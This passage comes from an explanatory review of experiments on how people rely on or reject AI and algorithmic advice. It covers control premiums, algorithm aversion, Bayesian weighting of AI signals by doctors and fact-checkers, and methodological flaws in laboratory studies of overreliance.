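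Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond what those rights helped them obtain. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, reached a similar result with a different method. She found pairs of lotteries that each participant considered equally good, then asked how much they would pay to make the choice themselves. Participants were willing to pay on average, even though choosing could not get them anything they liked better, and they paid more when the stakes and the risk were high.

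Meemann also varied whether chance or another person would make the decision if the participant did not. Participants seemed to pay mainly because they wanted to bring about their own outcomes, a motive called self-determination. Wanting to keep other people from interfering mattered only when participants stood to lose money. Self-determination would make people reluctant to delegate to any agent, while a dislike of interference might make them more reluctant to delegate to a person than to a machine. Together, the two motives could produce the pattern that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found, but this is a guess because Meemann's experiment had no AI agent.

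### When people can overrule the algorithm

If people want control, they should be more willing to adopt an algorithm they can overrule. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this with 300 participants who played firms. Two firms sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from whichever was cheaper. One group set their own prices. The others could adopt an algorithm that kept its price high as long as the rival did, and punished undercutting with a low price. For some, adopting the algorithm meant letting it set every price for the whole game, while for the rest it only recommended prices.

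Adoption averaged about 53 percent when the algorithm set the prices and 82 percent when it only recommended them. Adoption fell in both groups as participants played more games, and ranged from 45 to 86 percent depending on the group and the game.

The gap of 29 percentage points is consistent with a wish for control, but people without that wish would also prefer the recommendations, because they are free and people can ignore the bad ones. Participants who adopted the algorithm also didn't always follow its recommendations. When it recommended the high price, they chose that price only 50 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the game. If both firms adopted the algorithm, each earned 120 units a round when it set the prices, but only 69 when participants could overrule it.

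Some participants probably had strategic reasons for refusing. A firm that kept control could undercut a rival's algorithm, match its low price for a round, and then undercut it again. This happened in 44 of the 127 markets in which only one firm had handed over its pricing. In those markets, the firm using the algorithm earned about 21 units a round, compared with 90 in the rest. A firm exploited like this has a reason to drop the algorithm that has little to do with wanting control. The undercutters would have earned more by cooperating, so Normann and colleagues suspect they wanted to beat their opponents.

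Forecasting is a cleaner test because there is no rival to exploit the algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had participants choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, with money at stake. More people chose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly. A slight change gives little protection against a serious error, so a wish to have a say explains this better than distrust does. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that people in negotiations preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they gave up gains by not delegating.

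### Does algorithm aversion still need distrust?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" and reports five studies. In one, 361 people used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model and how far off each one was, some saw only their own results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast that was close enough earned them $1.

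Participants would have earned $1.78 on average from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own. Yet those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than they did.

Everyone in this study had to give up the same control to use the model, so a wish for control cannot by itself explain why watching the model made people less likely to choose it. But it could explain this in combination with a change in beliefs. For example, a participant might have a control premium of 50 cents. At first, she expects the model to earn her an extra dollar, so she chooses it. After watching it make mistakes, she expects only an extra 40 cents, so she keeps the decision. If her new belief is correct, her refusal does not show unwarranted distrust.

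The confidence ratings suggest that most participants were not like her. Those who had watched the model rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 or 2.6 out of 5, roughly the same as their confidence in themselves, even though the model was the better forecaster.

In another of the studies, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant, so they gave up control either way. Seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the other person. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. A wish for control cannot explain a preference between two other forecasters, so the explanation must be either distrust of the model or a liking for human judgement.

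Control may still have played some part. People were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though Dietvorst and colleagues warn that this comparison is across separate experiments. Overconfidence would produce the same difference, and they found direct evidence that it influenced people's choices. When the researchers paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5, participants became more confident in their own forecasts, their confidence in the model's did not noticeably change, and fewer of them chose the model.

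These results seem to conflict with those of Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, whose participants preferred the AI to the human. But in the older studies, people who had not watched the model also had more confidence in it than in the human. Hearing that an agent performs well may affect people differently from watching it repeatedly make mistakes. Attitudes may also have changed in the decade between the experiments, since most people now have some experience of AI. Distrust therefore still best explains why people abandon an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, but it doesn't explain well why people are reluctant to delegate to humans as well as to AI.

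People's reluctance also depends on what the algorithm is meant to do. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were willing from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings, but clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to predict their own choice. Both algorithms took the choice away, so the loss of control does not explain the difference. The willingness to use the first algorithm also suggests that many people's control premium is small, at least for choices like these.

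### Responsibility, learning and enjoyment

Having to answer for a hiring decision may lead a manager to keep it or to delegate it. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied delegation with 5,639 people who could choose between two charitable donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. Depending on their group, they could instead leave the choice to an AI or to another participant. Most people kept the decision. In the first study, 17 percent delegated to the AI and 7 percent to the human. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28 and 18 percent.

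When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 26 to 30 percent, while delegation to the human fell from 21 to 16 percent. People who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that they were justifying the transfer of an uncomfortable responsibility. If so, wanting to delegate may lead people to think highly of an AI, rather than the other way round. However, in the first study, only 19 percent of those who delegated to the AI said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44 percent of those who delegated to a human. People may not recognise this motive or want to admit it, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) reports that people dividing money were more likely to involve an AI if they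 held it more responsible for the result.

People may also keep a decision in order to learn. A trainee loan officer who hands every application to an AI may never become good at judging them herself. Learning cannot explain the choices in the business-student study, though, because participants got no feedback on the ten forecasts that determined their bonus.

Others refuse to delegate because they enjoy the activity. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of what people would like AI to do for them, argues that doing an activity can have value apart from its result. Someone who likes planning holidays may refuse an AI's help even if she expects it to produce a better itinerary. But the survey also found that people who trusted AI more wanted to automate more, so enjoyment does not replace trust as an explanation.

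### Is paying for control a mistake?

Whether Ines underrelies on the agent depends on her goals, and making her own decisions may be one of them. If she knows that deciding for herself costs her a dollar and still prefers to decide, she is getting something she wants, though a researcher who counts only her earnings will say that she underrelies. If she decides for herself because she wrongly thinks she is the better forecaster, she is making a mistake. To distinguish these cases, the researcher could tell her what her choice costs and let her choose again.

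As with Ines's unchecked summaries, the answer can change when the decision harms other people. Refusing to delegate can also benefit them. In the pricing experiment, participants who refused the algorithm or overruled it often lowered their own profits, but by the last game, prices were lower than in the group that had no algorithm, which would be good for customers.

An employer who wants staff to use an algorithm might let them adjust its output. This can reduce accuracy, because people's adjustments often make the output worse. Suppose employees are right 60 percent of the time on their own and the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time. If half of them use it unchanged, their average accuracy is 70 percent. If letting them adjust it persuades 80 percent of them to use it, and their changes reduce its accuracy to 75 percent, the average rises to 72 percent. If their changes reduce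 its accuracy to 70 percent, the average falls to 68 percent.

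## How can wrong beliefs about AI be told apart from poor use of its advice?

Someone who rejects good advice from an AI may think the AI is less accurate than it is, or may know how accurate it is and still give its advice too little weight. Discrimination loss, the points people lose by following an AI in the wrong cases, does not distinguish between these mistakes. To tell them apart, researchers ask people for a probability before and after they see the advice, sometimes with a scoring rule that rewards honest answers. They then compare the change with the one implied by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief after new evidence.

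### How far should a belief move?

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of a urinary tract infection, and then sees an AI's prediction. The AI flags 80 percent of infected patients (its sensitivity) and clears 60 percent of uninfected ones (its specificity). Of 100 patients like this one, 50 would be infected. The AI would flag 40 of them and 20 of the uninfected patients, so a flagged patient has a 40/60, or 67 percent, chance of being infected. It would clear 10 infected patients and 30 uninfected ones, so a cleared patient has a 10/40, or 25 percent, chance.

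For other starting beliefs, the calculation is easier with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the AI gives a particular result for infected patients and for uninfected ones. It is 0.80/0.40 = 2 for a positive result and 0.20/0.60 = 1/3 for a negative one. A doctor who is initially 80 percent sure that a patient is infected has odds of 4, so a negative result should lower her odds to 4/3, or a probability of 57 percent.

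To measure how far people depart from Bayes' rule, researchers usually raise the likelihood ratio to a power that they estimate from people's answers. This power is the weight a person gives the signal. A weight of 1 matches the rule, a lower weight means the person underreacts, and a higher one means they overreact. A doctor who lowers her probability estimate from 50 percent to 35 percent after a negative result, when she should have lowered it to 25 percent, has given the result a weight of about 0.55.

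### What the weight leaves unexplained

The doctor who stops at 35 percent may believe that the AI's sensitivity is only 67 percent. If so, 35 percent is the right answer given her belief, and her only mistake is about the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, leave open whether the radiologists they studied misapplied Bayes' rule or applied it correctly to a wrong belief about the AI. Researchers can narrow down the explanation by telling people how accurate the AI is, or by asking how accurate they think it is.

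Overconfidence is harder to detect. Suppose that when a doctor says an infection is 80 percent likely, only 65 percent of her patients turn out to have one. After a negative test result, she lowers her estimate to 57 percent, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a starting estimate of 80 percent. Starting from 65 percent, the correct figure is 38 percent. Comparing her two estimates would not reveal the error, because the comparison assumes the first is accurate.

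| Possible cause | Comparison that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the AI's accuracy | What people think its accuracy is, and its actual record |
| Overconfidence in one's own judgement | First answers and the true outcomes |
| Double counting of shared information | Updates when the AI has used evidence the person also sees, and when it has not |
| Reduced effort | Time spent and quality of people's own judgement, with and without the AI |

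### Danish doctors and the dipstick

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) compared how 372 Danish family doctors reacted to an AI and to a familiar test. The doctors came from more than a fifth of the country's primary care clinics. Each doctor assessed six invented patients, estimating the probability of a urinary tract infection before and after seeing a positive or negative result. Some doctors learned that the result came from a hypothetical AI tool that analysed patient records, and others that it came from a dipstick, a strip that detects signs of infection in urine. The researchers gave both the same accuracy, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 60 percent.

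A doctor who believed those figures should have reacted about equally to both, but beliefs moved by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41 percent) less after an AI result. Probably only a small part of this difference can be explained by doctors reasonably discounting an AI that partly repeats what they have just read. The descriptions contained little from the patient's records apart from age, diabetes and current prescriptions.

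In the AI group, 34 percent of doctors largely ignored the tool, changing their answers by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. Only 7 percent of the dipstick group did the same. Doctors who said they were sceptical of the tool or complained that they could not see how it worked were more likely to ignore it. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet." Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark.

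Huang and colleagues also linked the doctors' clinics to national records of consultations, prescriptions and hospital admissions to check whether the doctors who ignored the AI were worse doctors or had unusual patients. They found little sign of either. These doctors' clinics relied more on telephone consultations and used microscopes less, but did not differ noticeably in how often they prescribed antibiotics or in how many patients went to hospital with avoidable infections. Only two of the 25 comparisons were statistically significant, but the study could have missed moderate differences because only about 60 doctors ignored the AI.

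The rest of the doctors used the AI but made a different mistake. Applying the estimated weights to a patient with a 50 percent chance of infection gives these beliefs:

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick, all doctors | 68% | 23% |
| AI, all doctors | 65% | 35% |
| AI, only doctors who used it | 71% | 30% |

A negative result from a test with these properties is stronger evidence than a positive one. Doctors learn this about the dipstick in training, and those who used it took this into account. Doctors who used the AI had the same figures but treated its positive and negative results as equally strong. So they overreacted to positive results and underreacted to negative ones, and both errors made an infection seem more likely than it was. A doctor who makes these errors could prescribe too many antibiotics even if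 her overall trust in the AI is neither too high nor too low.

Their prescribing decisions fit this account. After a negative dipstick result, doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics changed their minds in 40 percent of cases. After a negative AI result, they did so about 15 percentage points less often. Prescribing after positive results did not differ significantly between the two tests. But these figures include doctors who ignored the AI, who would also have kept to a planned prescription after a negative result. The study's evidence that the AI's users had distorted beliefs is therefore stronger than its evidence that those beliefs changed their prescribing.

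### Counting the same evidence twice

A loan officer sees that an applicant has a short credit history and lowers her estimate of the chance of repayment. The AI then warns her about the applicant, largely because of the same short history, and she lowers it again. She is treating two overlapping pieces of evidence as independent, which economists call correlation neglect.

Huang and colleagues tested whether doctors allowed for overlap between the AI's prediction and other evidence. They showed the doctors three more patients, each with an AI prediction and a dipstick result that agreed. They told some doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, and others that it had not. If the AI had used the result well, seeing it again should not have changed the doctors' beliefs. Yet doctors in both groups moved their beliefs by about 21 points, and the groups differed by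 only 0.2 points.

Doctors who give an AI's prediction too little weight can still look accurate if they also double count evidence the AI has already used. Suppose a doctor starts at 50 percent and sees a positive AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 2 and a positive dipstick result with a ratio of 1.4. She gives the AI half its proper weight and the dipstick its full weight, which takes her to 66 percent. If the AI had already used the dipstick result, the correct answer is 67 percent, so her reasoning looks almost perfect. If it had not, the correct answer is 74 percent, and her underreaction is visible. The Danish results show a similar pattern. Doctors gave negative results a weight of 0.91, close to the ideal, when the evidence overlapped, but only 0.57 when it did not. A study that tested only overlapping evidence would therefore have missed most of the underreaction.

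The doctors also prescribed more after seeing a redundant positive dipstick result. For patients with the same mild symptoms, the prescribing rate roughly doubled, from 8.5 percent with the AI's prediction alone to about 17 percent with the prediction and the dipstick result. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because it covers only 130 decisions and the doctors always saw the version with the dipstick result later in the survey.

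Agarwal and colleagues found the same error among radiologists in an experiment first published in 2023. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and compared the readings with the pooled opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not make the group more accurate on average. Their readings improved when the predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain.

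The researchers show mathematically that a person who only gives an AI too little weight will still benefit from it, though less than they could, so something else must also have been wrong when AI help made readings worse. In the model that fitted the radiologists best, they underweighted the AI's prediction and also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

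*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for when double counting makes help harmful. It measures information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If *S* is the precision of everything the person knew beforehand, *A* is the precision of the AI's signal, and λ measures how much the two overlap, then

expected loss with the AI = 1/(*S* + *A*) + 2λ*A*/(*S* + *A*)²

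Without the AI, the loss is 1/*S*, so the AI does harm when the overlap λ is greater than ½(1 + *A*/*S*). With an overlap of 0.8 and a person whose precision is 10, an AI with a precision of 2 raises her expected loss from 0.100 to 0.106, while one with a precision of 10 lowers it to 0.090. A weak AI that mostly repeats what people know can therefore make their decisions worse, even if a stronger AI with the same overlap would improve them.

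### Measuring accuracy without a model of the mind

All these methods require assumptions about how people reason. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the fact-checking study mentioned earlier, describes a way to measure underreaction with far fewer. In its first stage, 1,501 people online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match the facts, so that about 70 percent of the statements marked 70 percent were true. For each probability *x*, they then compared two figures:

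- *V*(*x*): the share of statements that people judged correctly when the AI showed *x*.
- max(*x*, 1 − *x*): the share they would have judged correctly by following the AI.

Anyone who follows the AI when it gives a probability of 90 percent will be right 90 percent of the time. People who also know something themselves should do at least as well, so if *V*(0.9) is below 0.9, they are giving the AI too little weight. The researchers don't need to know what people believe about the AI or themselves, or how hard they tried, because *V* already includes the effects of these.

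Overall, people were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have got by copying the AI. But they did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and better when it was unsure. For example, when the AI's probability was 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time.

The curve also lets researchers predict how people would do under other arrangements, if their accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A second experiment tested five arrangements, and the predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without AI predictions, who did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. The researchers also used the curve to estimate the effect of a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access.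 People would still beat it on about 14 percent of statements, but having people judge those statements would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The curve shows that people underreact but not why. The study's finding that participants mainly overestimated themselves depends on a model of how people update their beliefs. The researchers estimated this model by comparing people's answers with and without the AI, assuming that everyone combines evidence in the same way. Under that assumption, removing overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1. Even with the AI's help, 29 percent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

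The radiologists had the opposite problem. The table applies both groups' estimated weights to an invented case in which a person's own evidence suggests a 70 percent chance that a statement is true and the AI's estimate is 20 percent. In this case, the two sources are independent and half of all statements are true.

| | Weight on own evidence | Weight on the AI | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
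| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 | 59% |

Both groups would call the statement true when the evidence favours false, and a switch fraction would record the same refusal to switch. But the fact-checkers mainly need feedback on their own mistakes, while the radiologists need a reason to take the AI more seriously. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. This is only a guess, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

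The fact-checkers also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50 percent chance of being true. Spending less time did little damage to their own judgement, except on statements that the AI rated as probably false, where the chance that their own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by nearly three percentage points. Many participants searched less because they had the AI's answer but then did not accept it, so they lost some of the benefit of both their own research and the AI's advice.

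### When people don't know how accurate the AI is

The Danish doctors and the fact-checkers received information about the AI's accuracy. Most chatbot users do not, so Bayes' rule gives no single answer for them, because the likelihood ratio depends on what they assume about the AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, with 377 people in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then told them only whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and they could revise their estimate.

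Under Bayes' rule, a signal of a given strength should move people most when they are uncertain. With a likelihood ratio of 2, someone at 50 percent should move up 17 points, and someone at 5 percent only about 5 points. Participants instead moved furthest when the AI contradicted a view they were almost sure of, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident view. Participants who received the AI's accuracy figures showed the same pattern. A single weight therefore describes them badly, and two studies could report different amounts of underreaction just because one used harder photographs.

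People also form expectations about an AI from its performance at other tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. It was right 30 percent of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60 percent when planning trips and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or delegated to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

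Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. A system that is good at one task may well be good at another, and participants could not have known that the researchers had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task.

Participants' slow learning within each task is a clearer fault. The researchers asked them in advance how they would change their estimate if the AI's next answer were right or wrong, and used this to calculate how much each person's estimate should change. The actual changes were about half as large. Errors in the hypothetical answers could make the changes look too small, and the strictest quality checks left only 3,430 usable updates, but the result was similar under looser checks.

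Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, had 240 people predict strangers' incomes or delegate the prediction to an AI. According to the paper's estimates, a 10-point higher belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21 percent, and 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14 percent. Researchers who measure only one of these beliefs may confuse its effect with the other's. They should also ask about the case at hand, because participants rated the AI's ability higher in particular cases than they had in general before the task. A general question alone would have understated their expectations.

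Slow learning can make the same person overrely on an AI in one task and underrely on it in the next. Suppose a participant has just seen the AI do well with pictures and starts a grammar task expecting it to be right 70 percent of the time. She gives that expectation as much weight as four observed answers. After the AI gets only three of ten answers right, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to 41 percent, but if she updates half as much, it falls only to 56 percent. She would be right half the time by guessing, so she should stop delegating. But because she underreacts to the AI's mistakes, she still expects it to do better than guessing and overrelies on it.

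If she had come from the grammar task instead, she might have started the picture questions expecting the AI to be right only 40 percent of the time. After it answered nine out of ten correctly, her estimate would rise to 58 percent, when it should be 76. If she thinks she can get 65 percent of the questions right herself, she will keep answering them without the AI, although it is right 90 percent of the time.

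## What do current laboratory studies get wrong?

Most laboratory evidence on reliance comes from people who answer short questions online, for small payments, about subjects they do not work in. These experiments can show whether a new explanation or warning changes behaviour. They are weaker evidence of how often people rely too much on AI at work or at home, because the participants often lack the knowledge, information or motive to decide well.

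### Participants who are new to the task

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, with an average sample of about 309 people. Twenty of the experiments used novices or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. Seven simulated the AI, and almost half of the 22 used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

If an online worker who has never assessed a loan accepts most of an AI's wrong advice, that is poor evidence of what an experienced loan officer would do. The officer may recognise the applications that the AI tends to misjudge. The worker can't, so her best strategy may be to follow the AI every time. But experts may make a different error. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

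The 22 experiments also had conflicting results about what helps. The changes that researchers tried improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. It is hard to know why, because the tasks, participants and AI systems varied so much. Recruiting people who do the task for a living would remove one of these differences. Where that is too expensive, researchers could train novices until they have some knowledge of the task that the AI lacks.

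### Decisions that nobody could have got right

Researchers can claim that participants decided badly only if the study gave them enough information to decide well. According to *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), participants need to know which actions they can take, what outcomes are possible and how the researchers will score each combination of action and outcome. They also need enough information to work out how likely each outcome is once they have seen the AI's advice.

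Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 (26 percent) gave participants enough information in at least one condition to justify such conclusions. Another 25 did not, and four reported too little detail to tell. Practice may have improved since 2021, though researchers still build on findings from those years.

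An invented study illustrates the problem. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights, with help from an AI that predicts delays and is right 80 percent of the time. They lose 50 cents each time they book a late flight or turn down one that is on time. Participants who also see explanations of the predictions follow wrong advice more often than those who don't. The researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

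Nobody has told the participants how often flights are late. Suppose the AI correctly flags 80 percent of late flights and wrongly flags 20 percent of punctual ones.

| Late flights per 100 | Late flights flagged | Punctual flights flagged | Chance that a flagged flight is late | Best choice after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | Don't book |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% | Book |

When a participant books a flagged flight, the researchers cannot tell whether she ignored good advice or assumed, as many travellers would, that most flights leave on time. The hypothetical study also includes a confidence figure for each prediction, but describes it only as the model's confidence. Hullman and colleagues suggest telling participants that the figure is the probability that this prediction is correct for a flight with these details. A participant could then find the best choice without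 knowing how common delays are.

Researchers can also misjudge people by paying them under one rule and grading them under another. Only seven of the 39 studies clearly used the same rule for both. Under a payment rule that Hullman and colleagues give as an example, booking a flight earns 50 cents if it is on time and loses a dollar if it is late, while declining loses 50 cents if it is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. A participant who thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a delay would lose 10 cents on average by booking and gain 2 cents by declining, so she should decline. If the AI had predicted an on-time flight, a researcher who counted only correct predictions would record underreliance six times out of ten, even though declining was the participant's best choice every time.

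Another common fault is to tell participants the AI's accuracy on old test data and then show them cases on which it does better or worse. If participants also learn the right answer after each case, they have to choose between the instructions and their own experience, and researchers can't call either choice a mistake.

An experiment with vague rules can show that an AI changed people's decisions, but not that the decisions were bad. Some researchers may leave the rules vague on purpose, because real decisions rarely come with a scoring formula. Hullman and colleagues argue that people outside the lab have their own goals and knowledge, which participants cannot be expected to bring to an artificial task. Vague rules leave participants guessing what the researchers want.

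### Having to give an answer

Most of the 22 experiments asked participants for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice. Giving a first answer makes people think about the problem and gives them a position to defend. Someone who opens a chatbot because she has no idea where to start has no such position. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore underestimate how readily people accept what a chatbot tells them.

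Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some participants to work without AI and comparing the groups. The difference shows the AI's average effect, but not which people changed their minds. To learn that too, researchers could ask for a first answer in a random third of the cases and check whether people behave differently in the rest.

Many experiments also require participants to choose one of the answers offered, whereas outside the laboratory they could say that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) removed this requirement in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them leave the answer blank or say that they didn't know. In one experiment, people without AI did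 so for 44 percent of the questions, compared with 3 percent for people who could consult a language model.

The AI's answers were nearly always wrong. Among participants who earned nothing extra for accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it. Confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The effect did not depend on people asking for advice; when the AI's answer appeared automatically, "I don't know" responses fell from 35 percent to 1 percent.

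A multiple-choice test would have missed part of this effect, because the AI changed whether people answered at all. A small addition to the procedure can also hide it. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after every question, people without AI said "I don't know" only 17 percent of the time, compared with 32 to 44 percent in the other experiments. They suspect that the rating encouraged people to guess.

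### Advice that is wrong too often

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately picked details that people rarely write about online, on which their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was likely to make up a wrong answer. If the AI's answers had been right, the fall in "I don't know" answers might only have shown sensible use of a reliable tool, since following good advice is usually rational. Their case is stronger because people with AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

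The participants, however, had no way of knowing that this model was bad at these questions. The researchers also tried three newer models. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good answers here too. If overreliance depends on what a person could have known, the experiments don't show how many participants overrelied.

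They also cannot show what would happen with an accurate AI. If the model had been right 90 percent of the time, people who followed it instead of saying "I don't know" would have got about 90 percent of the questions right, and the same behaviour would have looked like a success. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an accurate model, so we don't know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily with one.

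Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an AI that was wrong about half the time. They gave 1,372 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others.

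In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny. They add that it isn't necessarily irrational, and their own figures support them:

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
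|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

If the chatbot was right half the time, people with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall, more than people without it. If they had behaved the same way at every error rate, access would have reduced the share of puzzles they solved only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 64 percent of the time.

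The 79.8 percent acceptance rate also exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, and participants without it got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, including those on which people did not consult it. If the whole drop came from the 53 percent of cases in which they did, accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points, which is serious harm but much less than the acceptance rate suggests.

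Acceptance rates alone also can't be used to predict how many errors people will accept from a particular product, because that depends on how often the product is wrong. If people accept 80 percent of wrong answers, an AI that is wrong half the time will lead to 40 accepted errors per 100 answers, while one that is wrong 2 percent of the time will lead to 1.6. The acceptance rate may itself change with the error rate, since people have less reason to check an AI when they rarely see it make mistakes. But even if people accepted every wrong answer from the more accurate AI, there would be only two accepted errors per 100 answers.

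Researchers use high error rates partly because studying rare errors takes many participants. If 309 participants each see 15 cases and the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, they will see about 93 wrong answers in total. If it is wrong in four of the 15 cases, as in the student-support experiment by Spillner and colleagues, they will see 1,236. Researchers could compromise by giving separate groups an AI that is wrong 30, 10 or 2 percent of the time, with the most people in the 2 percent group, and checking whether acceptance changes. They could then combine the acceptance rate with a real product's error rate. They should also use mistakes that a real AI has made, because people may find planted ones easier or harder to spot.

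### Answers with nothing at stake

Of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues examined, 14 paid participants a flat fee. A participant in one of these studies who copies the AI's answers to finish early loses no money when those answers are wrong. Paying for accuracy instead does change behaviour, but by less than one might hope.

In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither paid nor charged for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. These are the results of the experiment in which participants saw a reminder of the rule with every question:

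| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment for accuracy | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment restored about a third of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI, and a smaller share of their willingness to say "I don't know". Paid participants with AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, instead of 5.3. They still lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for paid participants without it. The basic fee was only 30 pence, so the loss was not trivial to them. They may not have realised they were losing money, since a payment rule can make people care about accuracy without showing them that the AI is wrong.

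Shaw and Nave got a larger effect by combining payment with feedback. In their third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

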